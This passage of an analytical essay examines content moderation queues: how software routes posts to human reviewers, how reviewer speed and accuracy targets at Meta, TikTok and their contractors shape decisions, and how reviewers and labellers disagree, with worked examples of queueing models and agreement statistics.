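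Research on deferral mostly leaves this problem out. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) survey systems that combine people and models, using content moderation as their running example. They note that moderation guidelines are vague and change often, but their general framework still gives every case a true label and measures the errors of both people and machines against it. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) takes a method lawyers use to choose documents for review and adapts it to moderation. It mentions a different view, held by some policy experts, that fully automated moderation would be undesirable however accurate it was. That view makes sense only if human review has some purpose besides labeling posts correctly.

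### When reviewers can't keep up

So far each review has carried a fixed penalty of 0.1. In practice a review takes time that the reviewer could have spent on another post, and that time is worth more when the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng include this effect in their mathematical model of moderation.

The model divides time into short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The software can detect the post's type, such as text or video, but not whether the post is harmful. Each type has a lifetime, which is the number of periods for which people keep viewing a post of that type. A harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and a harmless one loses value in every period it is down.

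The software first keeps or removes each post based on how harmful posts of its type are on average, then decides whether to add it to the review queue. The first decision stands while the post waits, even if it is wrong. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software picks which waiting post they see, and the reviewer reverses the original decision if it was wrong.

If nobody reviews a post, the platform loses whenever that post differs from the average for its type. Lykouris and Weng call this idiosyncrasy loss. For a post of type k, it is r_k × ℓ_k, where ℓ_k is the post's lifetime and r_k is the expected loss per period under the better of the two automatic decisions. If somebody reviews the post, the platform loses r_k only for each period the post waits, which is delay loss. Classification loss arises when the software gets the average wrong because it has too few reviewed examples.

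Sending reviewers every post or none of them works badly. In one example, a post arrives every period and reviewers need two periods, on average, to finish one. If the platform sends them none, every post incurs its full idiosyncrasy loss, twice what an ideal policy would lose. If it sends them all, the queue grows until reviews come after people have stopped viewing the posts. A fixed threshold for admitting posts to the queue can also fail, because in the worst case every post that arrives is of a type the threshold excludes.

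The BACID algorithm adds a post of type k to the review queue only if the number of type-k posts already waiting is at most β × r_k × ℓ_k, where r_k is the loss per period without review and ℓ_k is the post's lifetime. The constant β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With four types that all have a lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 0.005. If the loss for a type is 1 per period, a post can join while 50 or fewer of its type are waiting. If the loss is 0.2 per period, the limit is 10. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and sends the post of that type that has waited longest.

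Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealised benchmark in which waiting for review causes no loss. They prove that BACID's average loss exceeds the benchmark's by an amount that grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime. For policies that ignore the queue, the worst case grows in proportion to that lifetime. If posts stayed in circulation 100 times longer, BACID's bound would grow about tenfold and the other policies' worst case would grow 100-fold. They also construct a setting in which no fixed rule based on queue length can beat square-root growth, even when every type's average cost is known, so BACID is close to the best possible. In a simulation of 500,000 periods, with the number of reviewers switching between nine and two, BACID stayed close to the benchmark and five policies that ignored congestion did much worse.

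The length of the queue in effect sets the penalty for sending a post to review. If a backlog raised that penalty in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.3, with reviewers still wrong 10% of the time, the range of probabilities that sends a post to a person would shrink from 0.05–0.62 to 0.11–0.46. A post with a 50% chance of breaking the rule would go to a person when the queue was short and be removed automatically when it was long. That may be the best use of scarce reviewers, but it would be hard to explain to the person who wrote the post.

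The problem is harder when the software also has to learn from reviewers' decisions, because they label only the posts it sends them. In another example, text posts are as likely to be harmful as harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. Texts have much longer lifetimes, so an algorithm that considers only the immediate benefit of each review keeps choosing texts. Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewers will almost certainly never see a video. Without that data, the software's estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, so it leaves them all up. They fix this by reserving some reviews for learning, which means spending review time on some posts that don't look urgent. A separate queue holds one post at a time, from a type that the software can't yet confidently call harmful or harmless on average, and the next free reviewer takes that post first.

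Lykouris and Weng acknowledge that their model assumes reviewers never err and that how harmful each type of post tends to be never changes. The model also has a weakness shared by any score that predicts labels. If reviewers always label a type of post the same way, r_k is close to zero and the algorithm gives that type almost no review, however much people dispute the rule. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a related problem, in which overloaded experts check imperfect software, and the best policies there are also thresholds. The paper also asks whether such a system can reach a point beyond which no policy keeps it safe, a sensible question to ask before relying on human review as a safeguard.

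### How Meta ranks the queue

Meta has treated its queues as a problem of this kind for years. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study how best to run Facebook's review system, which had thousands of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng summarise how that system worked. A post entered it when a user reported it or a classifier flagged it. Each queue ranked its posts by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review would take. When a reviewer became free, the system chose a queue that matched their language and skills and gave them its top post. It could also guarantee each queue a share of reviewers' time, so that the less urgent queues still got reviewed.

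Meta says it uses three factors to decide which posts people review first: severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it), and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta adopted this ranking because its reviewers had been spending most of their time on posts that users reported, many of which were harmless or minor, and because those decisions often did little to improve its classifiers. Software now settles some user reports without human review.

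The ranking makes sense if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible with each review, but it leaves gaps. When a classifier misses a violation, the post gets a low likelihood score, so a reviewer is unlikely to see it unless somebody reports it, and perhaps not even then. Without a reviewer's label, the classifier will probably miss the next similar post too, as with the videos in Lykouris and Weng's example. Counting virality also favours posts with large audiences over those with small ones, such as abuse that only a few people in a small community will see, though high severity can make up for that.

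All three factors also concern the harm of leaving a post up, and none measures the harm of taking it down or whether people disagree about the rule. Nuance, novelty and complexity are not among the factors Meta lists, so posts with those qualities rise in the queue only if they also look dangerous, popular or likely to break a rule. Meta nonetheless says the approach has let its reviewers concentrate on such posts, as well as on severe and viral ones.

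### Fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers

Meta used a separate system, High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), to pick out posts it might have removed by mistake and rank them for another review. It ranked them by the sensitivity of the topic, the probability that the removal was wrong, the number of people likely to see the post, and who had posted it. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what happened to one post in that queue.

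In January 2022, a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesperson had made an announcement about education for women and girls. Meta's rules banned praise of the Taliban but allowed news reporting about the group. Two reviewers still treated the post as praise, and Meta couldn't explain why.

Meta's software flagged the removal as a possible mistake and sent the post to HIPO, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta told the Oversight Board that this was because of the capacity it had allocated to that market and because the post had a lower priority score than others in the queue. In mid-2022 fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on HIPO, and they also did other kinds of review. That figure dates from some months after the removal, so it is only a rough guide to staffing while the post was waiting. Meta restored the post on 25 February 2022, and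 only because the Board had selected the newspaper's appeal.

The Oversight Board thought both the ranking and the staffing had failed. It thought a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have scored high enough for another review, especially as HIPO was supposed to consider who had posted it. The Board was also worried that there were fewer than 50 reviewers for a market the size of India, in a region where Meta had designated many groups as dangerous. It recommended that Meta examine whether HIPO could get better at finding mistakes about exceptions such as news reporting, add HIPO reviewers in every language, and measure how accurately reviewers applied the reporting exception. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta said of the last request that it was "assessing feasibility".

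The software correctly flagged a doubtful removal for a person to check, but the newspaper got no benefit from it. A company's total number of reviewers is a poor guide to whether this will happen, because a reviewer who can't read Urdu can't shorten the Urdu queue. Each language has its own backlog, so reviewers' time is scarcer in some languages than in others, and two equally doubtful posts can get different treatment because they are in different languages.

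### Letting people choose where to trust the model

In all of these systems, software determines when a person reviews a post. Lai and colleagues instead had people decide in advance where to trust the model, which they call conditional delegation. They modelled the task on AutoModerator, a tool that lets Reddit's volunteer moderators delete or report every comment containing a chosen word. Such a rule catches friendly swearing along with abuse. Under conditional delegation, the moderator picks a word, and the model's decision counts only for comments that contain it. For example, a moderator might trust the model on comments containing "you" because it is good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary remarks.

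The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers and dropped six who failed a simple check. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, which the model wasn't trained on. Each person searched the comments and wrote at least ten rules. A quarter wrote AutoModerator-style rules with no model. The rest could see the model's verdicts, and some also saw which words had influenced them.

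On both sets of comments, the model was more precise when it acted only within people's rules than when it acted on everything. The combination also beat the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse than those with no model at all, as measured by the combined precision of each person's rules. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list misled them. It included a swear word that usually signals an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appears in harmless Reddit comments, and many participants made it a rule. People could therefore improve a decent model by limiting where it acted, but this couldn't make up for a model that didn't suit the data.

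The study is limited because its participants were not moderators and its model was small by current standards. Its main measure was precision, so it provides little information about toxic comments that no one's rules covered. Later research has mostly tried to train the software to learn when to hand a case to a person. Punzi and colleagues selected 37 papers on models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and 53 on "learning to defer", where the system also takes into account how well the person would do. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil works out the best way to route each case between a model and outside experts, and studies how an attacker could manipulate the routing. On a platform, an attacker might word a post so that it never reaches a reviewer.

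Learned routing is probably better than hand-written rules at finding where a model makes mistakes. But it learns from past labels, so it can't identify topics that deserve a person's attention for other reasons. A moderator writing delegation rules could decide that software should never act alone on reclaimed slurs, however well it predicts reviewers' decisions. Lai and colleagues didn't test this kind of rule, since they paid participants for matching existing toxicity labels. The rule would also send reviewers more posts like those they got wrong in the Argentine case, so it would help only if they had the time and context to judge them better.

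## Setting how long each decision may take

Reviewers can use extra context only if they have time to read it. That time depends mostly on how many reviewers the platform pays for and how many posts it sends them.

Suppose a reviewer spends 6.5 hours of each working day making decisions and the rest on breaks, meetings and training. That is 23,400 seconds, enough for 468 decisions at 50 seconds each or 156 at 150 seconds. To make a million decisions a day, a platform would need about 2,140 reviewers at work at the faster pace and 6,410 at the slower one. If each reviewer works five days a week, the platform has to employ about 2,990 or 8,970, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

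The number of reviewers a platform pays for and the number of posts it sends them determine the average time per post, even if no one calls that a target. At Sama, Facebook's contractor in Nairobi, the target was usually 50 seconds, but employees told Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, that it could rise to 70 or fall to 36 depending on workload and staffing. In a 6.5-hour day, 200 reviewers can get through about 67,000 posts at 70 seconds each and 130,000 at 36.

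### Reported targets

Facebook has denied that it sets quotas. Silver wrote in 2018 that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". The company did estimate how long different kinds of posts should take, since nudity is usually obvious within seconds and impersonation isn't. She said the company used these estimates to plan staffing and that it encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

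*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a site in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the contractor Cognizant. One reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, which fits Silver's account, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories Newton had heard didn't reflect the everyday experience of most of the company's contractors.

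At Sama, managers compared each reviewer's average handle time with the target every week. Reviewers who were too slow could get a reprimand and then lose their place on the Facebook contract. Meta's spokesperson, Ben Walters, told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need. Sama didn't answer questions about its targets. One reviewer said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who would tell him that "the client" had seen his times were high. Meta's statement and the reviewer's account can both be true, because a platform doesn't have to give anyone a quota if it can see the contractor's average and the contractor is anxious to keep the business.

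TikTok's reviewers work faster still. For *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, interviewed contract workers in Bogotá. One had to review 900 videos in a nine-hour shift with two hours of breaks, or one every 28 seconds. Reviewers who missed their targets or came back late from a break could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. TBIJ (2025) said that neither TikTok nor its contractor Teleperformance had responded to its allegations about Colombia, although both issued statements about their commitment to employees' wellbeing.

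TikTok's own employees report similar numbers. In Berlin they watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, according to Jacobin's *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025). For *Unveiling* (2026), Gebrekidan interviewed 11 current and former workers in London, whose target was 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour. They had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed. A trade union supported Gebrekidan's research and Jacobin was covering a strike, so neither account is neutral, but the figures from the three cities are close.

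Other companies set comparable paces. A reviewer for the dating app Bumble told TBIJ (2023) that he had to handle 100 abuse reports an hour, though targets varied by task. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that reviewers in India handling content from several continents routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift.

| Workplace | Reported pace | Seconds per item | Reviewers needed for a million items a day | Source |
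|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several platforms, India | 1,500 in 8 hours | 19 | 820 | University of Queensland |
| TikTok, London | 172 an hour | 21 | 890 | Gebrekidan |
| TikTok contractor, Bogotá | 900 in 7 hours | 28 | 1,200 | TBIJ |
| Bumble | 100 an hour | 36 | 1,540 | TBIJ |
| Sama, Nairobi | 50 seconds each | 50 | 2,140 | Perrigo |
| Cognizant, Phoenix | up to 400 a day | 59 | 2,500 | Newton |

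The staffing column and the Phoenix figure of 59 seconds both assume 6.5 hours of decisions a day at every site. The items also differ, from short messages to long videos. Even so, the Phoenix row shows that completed decisions per shift are a safer basis for staffing than handle time alone. At 30 seconds each, 400 posts take only three hours and twenty minutes, so a manager who staffed the site from handle time would have hired roughly half the people it needed.

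### Accuracy scores

A reviewer could meet any time target by guessing, so contractors also score accuracy. In Phoenix, Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and a second Cognizant employee checked a random 50 or 60 of them. Facebook's staff then audited some of those checks. Reviewers who scored below the 95% target risked losing their jobs. The site never met that target for long and was at about 92% when Newton wrote. Another Cognizant site, in Tampa, regularly missed its 98% target, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. TikTok's London staff had to score at least 90%, and three lower scores in a row could put them on a "performance improvement plan", which one of them called a way of letting people go.

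Samples this small make the weekly score very noisy. With 50 audited decisions and a 95% target, a reviewer can make at most two mistakes and still meet the target. Someone who agrees with the auditors 95% of the time in the long run will make three or more in about 46% of weeks. Even a reviewer who agrees 98% of the time will miss the target in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four times a year. Waiting for three low scores in a row, as TikTok did, removes much of this noise. The 95% reviewer has about a 10% chance of missing the target three times in any given three-week period.

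In Phoenix and Nairobi, a reviewer who correctly removed a post but gave the wrong reason lost a point. Phoenix reviewers could appeal an error, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant later required a more senior colleague to approve each appeal before it went to the auditor.

Sama's accuracy target was 84%, much lower than Cognizant's. A reviewer there who spent 50 seconds on each post would get through about 580 in an eight-hour day, and could misjudge about 90 of them and still meet the target. The two contractors may have calculated their scores differently, but both worked for Facebook, and Sama's Nairobi office covered Ethiopia during a civil war.

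### How targets change decisions

Miguel had a low opinion of the score because, he told Newton, "accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, Cognizant would count them as correct. A reviewer who wants to keep the job therefore has reason to give the answer the auditor is likely to give. Suppose a reviewer thinks the Argentine poem is allowed but expects seven out of ten auditors to see a slur and call it a violation. Removing the poem is more likely to be scored as correct. The platform then records the removal but not the reviewer's doubt.

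Every post also affects a reviewer's measured speed, while only audited posts affect the accuracy score. Cognizant audited about one decision in 27, so spending an extra minute on a difficult post was certain to lower the day's count but had about a 4% chance of helping the accuracy score. In London, Gebrekidan found that time away from the queue, even a trip to the bathroom, lowered a worker's "utilization" score, and a colleague who did 0.2% better might get a bonus that the worker didn't.

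Asking for help is slow. When Miguel had a question, he raised his hand and waited for a colleague with more training to walk over, and the wait came out of his own time. Some questions reached Facebook, but every reviewer Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged this, apparently because they didn't want to annoy the client. So staff at the site made up their own policy. Facebook's rules didn't explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation, and three former reviewers said a team leader had decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Facebook's policy team should have made that decision, but probably never knew the question had come up.

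Reviewers in a hurry also prefer whatever takes the fewest steps. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 reviewers in India and watched some of them work over screen share. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet*, their 2025 summary for general readers, describes a reviewer whose software needed two steps to remove a post and four to make it less visible. To save time, she skipped posts flagged for reduced visibility, and these often stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. On some platforms, the same difference in steps led reviewers to remove posts they should only have made less visible. Another reviewer's supervisor told her to remove all the words the software highlighted in yellow from a profile, and she deleted them without considering the context. Over time, reviewers reduced long guidelines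 to a short list of obvious violations that they could remember.

Sometimes the quickest decision is to leave a post up. In its guidelines, Facebook told Sama's reviewers to approve a video after watching only the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a particular moment. Walters said the aim was to avoid wasting time on long videos that didn't appear to break any rules. Perrigo found several long Facebook Live videos from Ethiopia that contained incitement well past the opening. In one two-hour video, a man called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor. An Ethiopian group that monitors hate speech had reported it, and it stayed up for at least three months. Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule may explain such cases, though he doesn't show that a reviewer ever opened that video.

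### How much accuracy speed costs

All of this evidence, which comes from interviews, documents and watching people work, makes it very plausible that tight targets change decisions, but it can't show by how much. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderation decisions, and their study had no comparison group with looser targets.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) timed professional reviewers to test whether explanations shown alongside a post helped them decide faster. Structured explanations, which tagged the post, did, but showing reviewers the relevant policy made no measurable difference, with an estimated effect of 0.02 seconds, give or take 0.32. When reviewers saw only the post, the most accurate scored 92% and the least accurate 73%. Because reviewers differ this much, a study of time limits would need to compare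 each reviewer with themselves at different speeds. It would also need a better standard than the usual audit, such as the verdict of a panel with unlimited time and the full context.

A platform could easily run this study, because it already logs how long each decision takes and could vary the limit at random from week to week. It needs the results to know whether longer reviews are worthwhile. In the earlier example, a missed violation counts as a loss of 4, a wrongful removal as 1 and a review as 0.1. Suppose quick reviewers get 20% of posts wrong, and a review three times as long counts as 0.3 but halves the error rate to 10%. The longer review is then the best choice for posts with a 33% to 46% chance of breaking the rule. Posts less likely to break it should get the quick review or none, and the software should remove those more likely to. But if the extra time only cuts errors to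 15%, the longer review is never the best choice.

### Reviewers by language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each official EU language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses the numbers that X, formerly Twitter, reported in October 2023 to estimate what its reviewers could achieve in each language.

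Researchers started with every public tweet from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000 of them. In their simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they had attracted in ten minutes, and reviewers worked down the list at 100 tweets an hour. With the number of staff X reported, reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German users got meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets were in effect unmoderated. X gave no staffing figures for Turkish or Indonesian.

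The gap comes partly from staffing and partly from differences between the languages. Preventing most of the exposure required about 1,000 reviewers for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, because of the volume of Arabic tweets and the software's lower accuracy in ranking hateful ones. Equal numbers of reviewers would therefore still protect users very unequally. The staffing figures are three years old and date from a year after the tweets, with a change of owner in between. They are a better guide to how uneven the coverage was than to how many people X employs today.

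Headcounts may also not show how well reviewers know a language. A former TikTok reviewer in London told Gebrekidan that Portuguese colleagues who knew little of his language had used translation tools to cover its market until the company hired native speakers. Reviewers who have to translate a post before judging it have less of the allotted time left to judge it.

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, with wages based on $20 an hour and adjusted for local purchasing power. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of revenue. Their figures imply that moderators spend 36 seconds on each tweet, and the cost rises in proportion to that time. At 108 seconds a tweet, covering English would cost about 3.9% of revenue, which is still affordable compared with the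 fine. The cost of covering all eight languages in the study would rise from 7.9% to nearly 24%, which no company is likely to pay for one category of harm. Longer reviews are therefore realistic for some posts, but probably not for all.

### What a designer can change

Harder queues are the obvious place to spend more time. If 10% of a million daily posts get 150 seconds and the rest get 50, the average rises to 60 seconds and the platform needs about 2,560 reviewers a day instead of 2,140. With no extra hiring, roughly 167,000 posts a day would go unreviewed. The platform also has to identify hard posts before anyone reviews them, and classifier scores predict difficulty poorly. Sorting by type of violation is cruder but workable. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend separate queues of this kind, and Bumble's targets already varied by task.

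A platform can also stop penalising escalation by pausing the clock when a reviewer passes a post up and leaving that post out of their accuracy score. Reviewers would then have a reason to escalate any post that takes a long time to decide, and specialists are expensive. If reviewers escalate 1% of a million posts a day and each takes a specialist ten minutes, the platform needs about 256 specialists each day. At 5% it needs about 1,280. Auditing a sample of escalations to see whether they were reasonable would discourage lazy ones without making reviewers risk a penalty every time they escalate.

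Some of the time could come from easy queues. In a queue of 200,000 posts a day, for example, reviewers might agree with the software 98% of the time. Checking a random tenth of the posts and letting the software decide the rest would free about 385 reviewers, enough for 60,000 decisions of 150 seconds elsewhere. But about 3,600 decisions a day that a reviewer would have reversed would stand unless the people affected appealed. The platform could at least use the random tenth to learn whether the software is getting worse, which it wouldn't learn from appeals alone.

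Changing the software costs less than any of these. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest making rulebooks quick to search and giving every kind of action the same number of steps, so that reviewers can make a post less visible as quickly as they can remove it.

Platforms could also use handle times to plan staffing without holding individuals to them, as Silver said Facebook did. Managers would lose an easy way to spot people who aren't working, and the average might drift upwards. But they could still audit samples of work. TikTok describes doing this daily, as well as monitoring productivity, in a job advert for staff who oversee contractors' labelling. Changing the contract would be harder, because a contractor that earns more by clearing more posts will press its reviewers to hurry whatever the platform tells it to encourage. The platform would have to pay for reviewers' hours instead of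 finished decisions, and accept that some posts will wait in a busy week.

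## Checking whether reviewers agree

Platforms check a reviewer's work by having someone else judge the same posts. Cognizant's auditors did this in Phoenix, and so do the people who estimate how many of Meta's removals were mistakes. The accuracy that platforms report is therefore a measure of agreement between two people, or sometimes three.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of posts on which two reviewers make the same decision. It tends to look high in moderation because most posts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each remove 100 of the same 1,000 posts, and their raw agreement is 90%. They disagree about 100 posts, so each removed 50 that the other kept. They both removed only 50, which means each reviewer removed just half of the posts that the other did.

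Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If these two reviewers each removed 10% of posts at random, they would both remove a post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of posts. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate". Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

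Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. When Tonneau and colleagues had people label tweets, raw agreement was above 97% for both scams and adult content, but kappa was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams.

The accuracy scores that contractors give their reviewers are a form of raw agreement, so they have the same flaw. In a queue where the auditor would remove 10% of posts, a reviewer who never removed anything would score 90%. That score would have met TikTok's target in London and been well above Sama's in Nairobi.

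Kappa falls when violations are rare, even if the reviewers are just as good. Two reviewers who each judge 95% of posts correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 90.5% of posts in any queue. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the posts break the rule and 0.45 if only 5% do. Tonneau and colleagues give rarity as one reason for the low figure on scams. A platform can use kappa to compare pairs of reviewers on the same queue, but comparing a nudity queue with a hate speech queue is risky. It helps to report a simpler number as well, such as how many of the posts removed by at least one reviewer were removed by both. In the first example it was 50 out of 150.

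### What a majority vote can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable reviewers is to ask several and follow the majority. Suppose three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of posts, so this method takes an average of about 2.2 reviews per post.

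That calculation depends heavily on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer is still right 90% of the time, but half of each one's mistakes have a common cause, such as software that shows only one image of a carousel. All three are then wrong together on 5% of posts. The majority is right only 94.2% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 95%. The second review of the Argentine poem was a weak check for this reason, since another person with the same partial view was likely to repeat the mistake. Shared mistakes also raise kappa, because reviewers who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

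Majority voting lowers accuracy on posts that most reviewers misjudge. If three reviewers judge a post independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has about a 35% chance.

All of this assumes there is a right answer. Consider again a post that 60% of reviewers would remove, and suppose all the reviewers fully understand both the post and the rule. A randomly chosen panel of three, deciding by majority vote, will remove it about 65% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on who is working. A panel of 101 will remove it about 98% of the time. The larger panel is far more consistent, but it only shows which opinion is more common among these reviewers, and a pool hired in another country might have the opposite majority.

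*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which experts such as scholars and journalists label AI models' answers, and those labels become the standard for automated judges. When the experts disagree, a senior expert usually settles the case, and the pattern of disagreements helps to improve the instructions. Cases of "reasonable pluralism", where experts disagree at a deep level, go to a larger group working from the same guidelines. This gives a steadier answer, though somebody still has to choose the group.

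*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) was an early proposal for making that choice openly. Whoever runs a classifier specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how jurors with those characteristics would vote. The person running it still has to decide who ought to be on the jury, but the outcome no longer depends by default on whoever the platform was able to hire.

### How often moderators overrule each other

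Most research on disagreement uses paid volunteers or crowd workers. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) instead studied working moderators, who were unpaid. They collected five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, all made before December 2022. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it.

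Most of these disputes were people correcting crude software. In 87% of them a bot acted first and a person last, and the person was nearly always restoring something the bot had removed. One bot took down a joke about body fat because the writer had called himself a "europoor", a word on its list of racist terms. A person acted both first and last in only about 8% of disputes, or roughly one case in a hundred overall. (The paper also says that 54% of disputes involved only people. That doesn't fit this breakdown, and may be a count of individual actions.)

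The disagreement rate of one in a hundred is probably far below the rate at which these moderators would disagree if they all judged the same comments. The logs contain 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so most comments got a single decision, and those counted as undisputed usually had no second review.

The logs are more useful for showing what people argue about. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases that had a recorded reason, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group from one community descends on another, were also more common among disputes. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, led to few disputes. Alipour and colleagues also trained a model to predict the final decision from a comment's text. Disputes between people were harder to predict than ordinary human decisions. Cases in which people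 had overruled a bot were easier, which suggests that most of them were plain mistakes by the bot.

When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had moderated the community for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. That may be right, but senior moderators also have more standing to overrule people, and the study treats the last decision as correct. A gap of 51 days is also small for moderators who joined over many years. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so other parts of Reddit may look different.

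### Who the labellers are

Researchers who recruit their own labellers can give every post to several people, which makes disagreement much easier to measure. *ToxiREX* (2026) had three fluent speakers label each of about 2,900 Reddit comments in six languages. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The experts who labelled the English and Dutch comments agreed with each other no more than the students who labelled the rest did.

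In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how members of a group and outsiders judge posts about that group. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders tended to miss harm that Asian raters saw.

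These posts were machine-written, and so was the conversation around many of them, so the 27.5% may not hold on real platforms. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. That is partly a factual question about how other people would react, and members of the group are likely to know more about it. The result is a good argument for consulting them, but it doesn't show that the two sides had different values.

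Consulting the people a slur targets doesn't produce a single answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed. They asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur for a group they belonged to, with 100 posts for each slur. Agreement was barely above chance for the n-word, at 0.06, and only 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Telling participants to assume that the writer belonged to the group made little difference to their agreement on whether to report a post. In interviews with seven participants, people's own histories with the words seemed to explain some of the variation.

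The sample was tiny, the participants had no training, and the posts came with little context. Participants also applied their own sense of hate speech instead of a platform's rule, which would lower agreement in almost any group. Still, Meta makes an exception for slurs used in an empowering way, and reviewers who apply it have to judge something that members of the targeted group disagree about themselves. Adding a gay or Black reviewer would bring in relevant knowledge but would not settle that disagreement.

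*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) measured the effect of written rules. Annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, once by Facebook's Community Standards and once by their own opinion of what should be allowed.

| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues | Native speakers | 540,000 tweets, as hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.50 |
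| *ToxiREX* | Three fluent speakers per comment | About 2,900 Reddit comments | 0.42 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 828 people in the US | 6,822 machine-written posts | 0.30 to 0.47, by group |
| Chance and colleagues | 21 members of the targeted groups | 300 posts containing slurs | 0.06 to 0.21, by slur |
| *Who Should Set the Standards?* | Annotators using Facebook's rules | Arabic posts that Facebook removed | 0.52 |
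| *Who Should Set the Standards?* | The same annotators, using their own opinion | The same posts | 0.37 |

The figures are all kappas or alphas, which depend partly on the share of bad posts in the sample. That share differed between studies, as did the questions, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

Reviewers' labels also vary with their politics and nationality. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that people's political and racial attitudes correlate with what they call toxic, including how they judge African American English. Earlier work that Chance and colleagues review found large differences between countries, partly because people read sarcasm differently. But the survey warns against inferring an individual's labels from their group, and reports that adding demographic details to a model may improve its predictions only slightly. So a platform can't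 represent "the conservative view" or "the Muslim view" by hiring one conservative or one Muslim reviewer.

### Disagreement that survives rules and context

The platform could remove some of this disagreement by designing the review process better. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), on labelling in political science, separates resolvable disagreement, which better design can reduce, from irreducible disagreement, which reflects real differences in how people evaluate things. It describes the boundary between the two as a continuum, and it would help a designer to know roughly where a given queue lies on it.

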